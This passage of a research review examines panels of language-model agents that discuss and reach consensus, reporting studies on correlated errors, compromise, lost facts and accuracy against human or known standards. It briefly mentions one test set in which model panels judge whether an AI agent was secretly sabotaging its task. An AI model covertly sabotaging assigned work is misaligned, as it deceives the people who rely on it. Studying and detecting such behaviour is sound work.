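All of these rules produce an answer even when the agents have good reasons to disagree. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (June 2026), Wawer and Chudziak argued against forcing agreement on questions that depend on values. In their content moderation example, five agents running on the same model decide whether to keep or remove a post, each from a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

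The program calculates the average similarity of the agents' written reasons and the share of agents who support the most popular decision. It compares each figure with a threshold that the designer sets, which gives four possible cases. For a test on 600 posts from a hate-speech dataset, the last two columns show how many posts fell into each case and how much human annotators disagreed about them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

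| Reasons | Decisions | What the program does | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | Decides automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Agree | Decides, and keeps the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Split | Looks for more context or holds another round | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Split | Sends the post to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

The last row matters most to the argument. If agents describe a post in the same way but disagree about removing it, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and more discussion would only hide that difference. If their reasons differ, they may have understood the post differently, and more information could help. The rule for that case needs a round limit, because a panel that stays split could otherwise keep looking for context forever.

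The same distinction applies to essays. Suppose two agents both point to the missing conclusion, but one gives the essay a 4 out of 10 and the other a 7. They disagree only about how much a conclusion matters, so the panel should defer to the teacher or the rubric. If one agent mentions the conclusion and the other the spelling, each should read the other's comments first.

The test supports part of this scheme, because human annotators disagreed more about the posts that split the agents. But their disagreement differed by only 0.03 between the two kinds of split, which is weak support for sending one kind to a person and the other back for more discussion. The automatic decisions are a bigger concern, because annotators still disagreed a lot when agents agreed for similar reasons (0.638), far more than when agents agreed for different reasons (0.351). There were only 24 such posts, but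 the result fits the earlier point that agreement is weaker evidence when the agents are not independent.

Wawer and Chudziak also checked whether the four cases could identify the posts that people disagreed about most, about a third of the sample. Their method found 84.5% of these posts, but only 40.1% of the posts it flagged were in that group. By these figures, it flagged about 70% of all posts, so sending every flagged post to a person would save little work. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.548, compared with 0.503 for a method that looked only at how much the reasons differed. Wawer and Chudziak did not test whether the full set of routing rules leads to better decisions.

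The reasons to produce a decision anyway are mostly practical. Li and colleagues' panel is for patients with a torn aorta, and there may be no time to assemble the specialists who would settle a disagreement. A platform that receives millions of posts can't send a large share of them to moderators, and a moderator would only add one more opinion on posts that people already disagree about. Leaving a case open also means that the post stays up or the patient waits.

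Stronger considerations can override the default actions in Wawer and Chudziak's rules. If the risk is high or a legal requirement applies, the program sends the case to a person even if all the agents agree. If the risk is low and human review is expensive, the program adopts the most popular decision even if the agents are split, and keeps their different explanations.

A panel can reach a decision without any agent having to change its rating to agree with the others. A program can take the median of the private ratings and report it with the gap between the highest and lowest, so that whoever uses the result knows how much the agents disagreed. For ratings of 8, 5 and 5, it would report a 5 with a gap of 3.

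If a panel holds a discussion, the program should decide before it starts whether to involve a person. A rule that sends every essay with a rating gap above 2 to a teacher would send this one if applied while the ratings are still private. After the discussion, the gap is 0.75 under either routing rule, so the teacher would not see the essay.

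## Whether the agreed rating is accurate

If the agents' median rating is 5 with a gap of 3, the gap shows how much they disagreed, but the essay may still deserve a 7. Checking the rating's accuracy requires a standard from outside the panel.

The most reliable standard is a known answer, such as the number of disks in a jar. Later events can also settle a question, such as who won a football match. But one result can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so testing forecasts requires many events. For essays, the usual standard is an average of human ratings, which reflects the markers' own habits. The lenient judge came closest to the human marks on Korean essays partly because the human markers were generous too. For some questions, such as how likely a new kind of cyberattack is to succeed, no standard exists. Researchers can then only test the panel on similar questions with known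 answers, or compare it with human experts, who may also be wrong.

### What agreement is worth when agents share errors

Suppose three agents each decide whether an essay passes, and each is right on 80% of essays. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of essays (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose that the agents always give the same verdict on a random half of the essays. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but all three are right on 65.6% of essays and all three wrong on 10.4%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 86.3% of the time.

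| Essays on which the agents think alike | Unanimous verdicts | Share of unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 98.5% |
| Half | 76% | 86.3% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

The more often panels agree, the less informative their agreement is. If discussion brings every panel to a unanimous verdict, we can't use unanimity to tell the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

The same is true of ratings on a scale. If each agent's typical error is 1 point and the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error they all share is about 0.89 points. Discussion could bring the agents to complete agreement without reducing that shared error.

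*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. By the formula for dependent raters, these judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar ceiling, with negligible benefit from judges beyond the fifth.

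Agents that use better models can still agree on a wrong rating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone don't show which one.

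### What a panel has to beat

A panel is worth running only if its agreed rating is more accurate than both a single agent's rating and an average of independent ratings that uses as much computation as the panel.

Three agents that speak for four rounds make 12 model calls, so their agreed rating should be compared with 12 separate ratings rather than three. This comparison still slightly favours the panel, because its later calls also process a longer transcript. The benefit of the nine extra ratings depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.21, 12 ratings are worth 3.6 uncorrelated ones, and three are worth 2.1. With a correlation of 0.8, 12 ratings are worth 1.22 and three are worth 1.15, so asking the same model again adds almost nothing.

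Some studies also compare the panel with its best member. This test is harder, and it is partly unfair because researchers usually identify the best member after seeing the results.

### Human codes: small losses from discussion

The test closest to marking against a rubric comes from education research. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had agents label 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring. The agents decided whether each of eight codes, such as "Encouragement" or "Guiding Feedback", applied to each segment. The study judged accuracy against labels that trained human coders had agreed on.

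Two agents first labelled a segment separately and then discussed any differences. If they still disagreed, a third agent with a neutral persona decided. The first two agents had balanced, bold or empathetic personas, in matching or mixed pairs. The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

Mixed personas delayed agreement in four of the six models. At the lowest temperature, they cut the odds that a pair would agree at once by 20% to 46%. They did not make the pair more likely to end without agreement, so the disagreement personas created was mostly temporary. They had no significant effect on accuracy in any model.

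The table shows how often the final labels matched the human ones, averaged over all the settings.

| Model | Single agent | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| OpenHermes V2 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 81.6% |

The single agent used less computation than the panel and did as well or better in five of the six models. Borchers and colleagues then looked for exceptions by testing 432 combinations of model, code, persona and temperature. Of the 70 significant differences, 65 favoured the single agent. The five that favoured the panel all came from one model, OpenHermes, on one code, "Guiding Feedback".

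Even those gains may have come less from argument than from the agents simply trying again. Two researchers read 150 of the conversations in which OpenHermes had corrected that code and found a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns.

The percentages in the table also overstate how good the coding was, because most codes are rare. Based on how often the human labels used each code, a program that never applied any code would match about 92% of the decisions, more than any model or panel did. The comparison between panel and single agent still holds, but neither was a good coder by this measure. Similarly, on essays, the panel of strict and lenient judges had larger errors than a single judge.

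### A logic puzzle: more agreement, right and wrong

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao used recordings of 100 human groups working on the Wason selection task. Four cards each show a letter or a number, and the group has to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, and most people get it wrong.

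For each human group, Shao created a group of agents and gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering. The same code then scored the people and the agents.

People reached full agreement in 24% of groups, but about a fifth of participants never posted a message, which made unanimity harder. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, people agreed 51.1% of the time, while agents replaying the same groups agreed 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

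Shao also ran a version that replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", so that the agents could not recognise the well-known answer. The table covers all 100 groups.

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
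| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

In reasoning mode, almost every group agreed on both versions, but most groups were right on one version and wrong on the other. Anyone who saw only the agreement would have trusted both answers equally. The rewording also made the rule less natural, so the reworded puzzle may have been harder as well as less familiar.

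As a control, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle and let each agent keep working alone. In chat mode, 31.0% of these groups ended with identical answers, and 85% of those answers were right. With the messages visible, 87.0% of groups agreed, but only 63% of the agreed answers were right. Discussion roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26.3% to 55.0%, but multiplied the share that agreed on a wrong one by almost seven, from 4.7% to 32.0%. It therefore helped many groups but made agreement a less reliable sign that the answer was right.

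In reasoning mode, messages could not make the agreed answers more accurate, because the 91.0% of groups that agreed without messages all chose the right answer. With messages, 88.3% of groups agreed on the right answer and 11.7% on a wrong one.

The experiment tested whether agents can stand in for people, so the agents started from people's mistakes. A model left to solve the puzzle itself does far better than people do. The results therefore show how agents handle planted errors, and are weaker evidence about a panel whose members form their own first opinions.

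### Estimates and forecasts: a gain from mixing models

The best evidence in favour of discussion comes from Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, whose agents formed their own opinions before talking to each other. Each group had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The groups rated conference papers, estimated how many disks were in a jar, judged whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. The models exchanged messages of about seven words for at most ten rounds.

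| Task | Standard | Groups that agreed | Best single model, compared with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | True count | 167 of 168 | Gemini, more accurate |
| Conference papers | Editors' decisions | 600 of 600 | Claude, more accurate |
| Sabotage | Known labels | 299 of 300 | Claude, no clear difference |
| World Cup | Results | 175 of 176 | Gemini, more accurate |

Nearly every group converged, so agreement was again no guide to which answers to trust. But on all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of the same three agents' opening answers. The gains were modest. In the jar task, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5.

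The researchers did not match the compute used by the two methods. For example, they compared 12 group answers with the average of 36 independent ones, which equalises the number of agents but ignores the model calls used in the chats. More independent answers would probably not have closed the gap, because averaging 36 answers already removes most of the random error and leaves the error the models have in common.

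The discussion itself also seems to have helped, beyond letting the models see each other's estimates. In a separate condition of the jar task, each model saw the other two estimates and revised its own without talking, which helped less than discussion did but still helped.

The agents' private ratings after the discussion kept the gain in accuracy. For the papers and the sabotage cases, the agents mostly repeated the agreed score. For the jars, their private estimates were at least as accurate as the agreed ones on all 14 pictures. A designer who already runs a discussion therefore loses no accuracy by asking each agent for one more rating at the end.

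When the researchers replaced the mixed groups with three copies of one model, on the jars and a sample of the papers, the benefit disappeared. For all three models, discussion between copies did no better than averaging their first answers. This matters for role-prompted panels because many run on a single model. The copies had no personas, so the experiment didn't test whether role prompts could supply the missing diversity, but the mixed personas used by Borchers and colleagues did not supply it.

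On three of the tasks, the best model alone would have been more accurate than the discussion. But the best model changed from task to task. Gemini was best on jars and football and worst on papers and sabotage. Without a set of solved examples, a designer can't know which model to pick, so a mixed panel is a reasonable hedge.

The World Cup forecasts were also compared with betting-market prices. Across 44 events, the panels' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the market's, although the models had no news from the year before the tournament. With so few events, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, and the favourites won 35 of the 44. Gemini working alone also matched the market.

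### When one agent knows more than the others

If one member of a panel is better than the rest, the others should defer to it, but *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tend to compromise.

In their first set of tests, the researchers had four agents rank items, such as 15 pieces of equipment by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. They gave one agent the official expert reasoning. The agents answered alone, discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order, and then voted. Even when the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, the team's error was 59% to 82% higher than the expert's own, depending on the task. Naming the expert made no clear difference to the error, so the teams' main problem was failing to use the expert's knowledge rather than not knowing who the expert was.

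In one transcript, the expert explained that the portable heater should rank low because the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that made more such compromises had significantly larger errors, and teams whose members deferred to the expert had smaller ones. Compromise would make a rating less accurate in the same way. If one agent gives an essay a 2 because it has spotted a copied paragraph, and three others miss it and give the essay a 4, averaging their scores produces 3.5.

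Larger teams did worse relative to the expert, but their results barely changed when one agent was instructed to promote the worst possible ranking. Presumably the other agents diluted its influence, as they did the expert's.

These tests used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The second set of tests used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. For each question in this set, the expert was the model that did best on it.

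| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
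| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline figure, that teams fall short by up to 41.1%, compares the team's 28.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with the score in the last column, which no real method can reach without knowing the answers. The team scored only one point below the best single model on that benchmark, and between half a point and two points below it on three of the others. Only the loss on mathematics is large. With 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller differences could be chance.

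The results in the first two columns are more favourable to discussion, which beat a simple vote on all five benchmarks. But discussion used several times as many model calls, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

When Pappu and colleagues told the team which model was strongest on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. In practice nobody has that information, and the experiments on confidence routing showed that the agents' own confidence is a poor substitute for it.

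### Delphi panels

The Delphi panels of Lorenz and Fritz avoid some of these problems. Their five agents, each with a different specialist persona, read the mediator's anonymous summary and then all revise at the same time, so no agent speaks first or last. The method also produces five private estimates instead of the single one produced by speaking in turn.

Lorenz and Fritz are interested in quantities with no known value, such as the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. They therefore tested the panels on a related task with known answers. Three public benchmarks record how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The panels saw all the results except one, which they had to estimate.

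The estimates were accurate, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other results. The models had not simply memorised the scores. On the only benchmark old enough for them to have done so, their errors were roughly three to four times larger when they had to recall the scores without seeing the other results. The estimates also depended on the evidence, since their correlation with the true results on that benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22 when the researchers hid the names of the AI agents and the benchmark.

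They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates of the chance of successful malware development differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement with the human experts was weaker for open-ended counts and distant forecasts. Both models' panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, compared with the human experts' 120.

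None of this shows that discussion helped. The tests against known results used a single round, so they measured the average of five independent estimates. The repeated expert studies had two rounds, but there was no right answer to compare the ratings with.

It also does not show that the personas helped. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates of malware risk changed by only 2 to 3 points, and there was no standard for judging which estimates were better. The choice of model mattered more. In the ransomware study, before the summary, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, but the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4. A user who looked at only one model's panel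 would see near-perfect agreement and miss that another model's panel agreed just as closely on a different number. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round estimates and from the disagreement between models.

One question from the ransomware study shows how an anonymous summary can still spread an error. The briefing put the average ransom at $550,000 when victims pay, and the share of victims who pay at 30%. The question was meant to be about the average when victims pay. Four of the five Claude agents multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the fifth started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. The summary then reported an average of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate. Although the fifth agent had read the question correctly and received no argument against its reading, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that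 it was "an outlier on the high side".

The GPT-5.1 panel split the same way, but its lone dissenter kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had factored the chance of payment into theirs. Neither panel corrected the majority's error. A clearer question solved the problem, and every agent on both panels then started within 6% of $550,000.

### When there is no standard

An earlier Delphi study, *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), did not test whether its agents' consensus was accurate. It gave GPT-4o mini agents random nationalities, educations and specialities and had them discuss the future of generative AI for five rounds. Bertolotti and Mari ran the study three times, but only to check whether the results were consistent. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the agents did not differ in strength of personality.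 The ransom question is a counterexample, since an agent can follow the average without a stronger personality pushing it.

Without a standard, one option is to judge the discussion instead of its result. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, proposed four measures:

- engagement, or how much agents change their positions, with more credit for changes that come with good reasons
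- responsiveness, or how often an agent moves towards the others after reading them
- the spread of influence, which is low when everyone follows one agent
- balance, which is high when disagreement shrinks gradually and low when it collapses at once or swings back and forth

The researchers tested whether these measures were related to accuracy by applying them to debates on 100 multiple-choice questions. Reaching consensus correlated only weakly with being right (Spearman correlation of 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the models), while the average of the four measures correlated more strongly (0.52 to 0.57). When most agents were wrong at the start, debates that scored high on the measures ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those that scored low.

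That last comparison is partly circular, because a panel that starts with a wrong majority can recover only if agents change their answers, and the engagement measure includes those changes. The measures also use another model's scores for the quality of each agent's reasoning, and a model that can solve the question may score correct reasoning higher. The debates ran on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all old models now.

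Of the four measures, evenly spread influence was most strongly linked to correct answers. This seems to conflict with the finding that teams do better when they follow the expert, but the difference may come from the set-ups. Pitre and colleagues gave their agents complementary jobs, such as checking evidence or looking for flaws, so a dominant agent probably kept the others' useful work from influencing the answer. In the Moon exercise, one agent had the expert's reasoning and the others had nothing comparable to add.

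### What discussion leaves out

A panel's final statement can also be incomplete. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into individual facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

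Before the discussion, the agents' messages contained almost every critical fact. By the end, between 21.7% and 72.4% of those facts had disappeared from all the messages, depending on the model, the topic and whose messages each agent could read. The agents' positions also grew more alike. Some loss would occur without discussion, because models drop details when they rewrite their own text. With GPT-4.1 on the news stories, 19.2% of the critical facts disappeared after three rounds of rewriting alone, compared with 67.8% after three rounds of discussion.

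An agent that leaves a fact out of its message may still have it in its instructions, but the other agents never had it, and a person who reads only the final statement won't see it. The facts that the agents kept were more general than the ones they left out. In an essay panel, an agent might similarly replace "the third paragraph repeats the first" with "the organisation is uneven", which another agent can't check.

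The researchers also took moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the panel's verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. This figure overstates the harm, because the sample included no wrong answers that discussion could have corrected. Some answers might also have changed if the model had judged the same case again without discussion.

Personas affected the agents' positions but not how many facts they dropped. "Stubborn" agents, for example, disagreed for longer but dropped about as many facts as the others. Panels mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a mix of three GPT models kept 35.7%. Most of this apparent benefit of diversity comes from including models that drop fewer facts. When each model worked only with copies of itself, Gemini and Qwen kept far more facts than GPT-4.1,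 and the three models averaged about 56%.

False claims survived more often than the results with a saboteur in the ranking tests would suggest. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false claim, it appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as false when it could read the whole story. Averaging dilutes a bad ranking, but a false claim can pass unchanged from message to message, especially when no single agent has enough of the story to refute it.

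Most essay-marking panels are less exposed to this problem, because every agent can reread the whole essay in every round. The risk is greater when agents are given different documents, or when a later agent sees only a summary.

### Stronger models

None of these discussion experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable models they used included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used only small models and leave open whether their gain would persist with frontier models.

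The benefit of using a panel could shrink as single agents get stronger, because they leave less for it to correct and the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that other strong models share. In Shao's experiment, the reasoning mode solved the original puzzle so often without messages that discussion could only do harm.

But newer models may also be harder to mislead. In the audit experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed its estimate a lot when given documents, but hardly at all when a colleague simply disagreed. A panel of such agents might pass on useful evidence while spreading fewer unsupported errors, but it would still have no way to detect an error that every agent made from the start.
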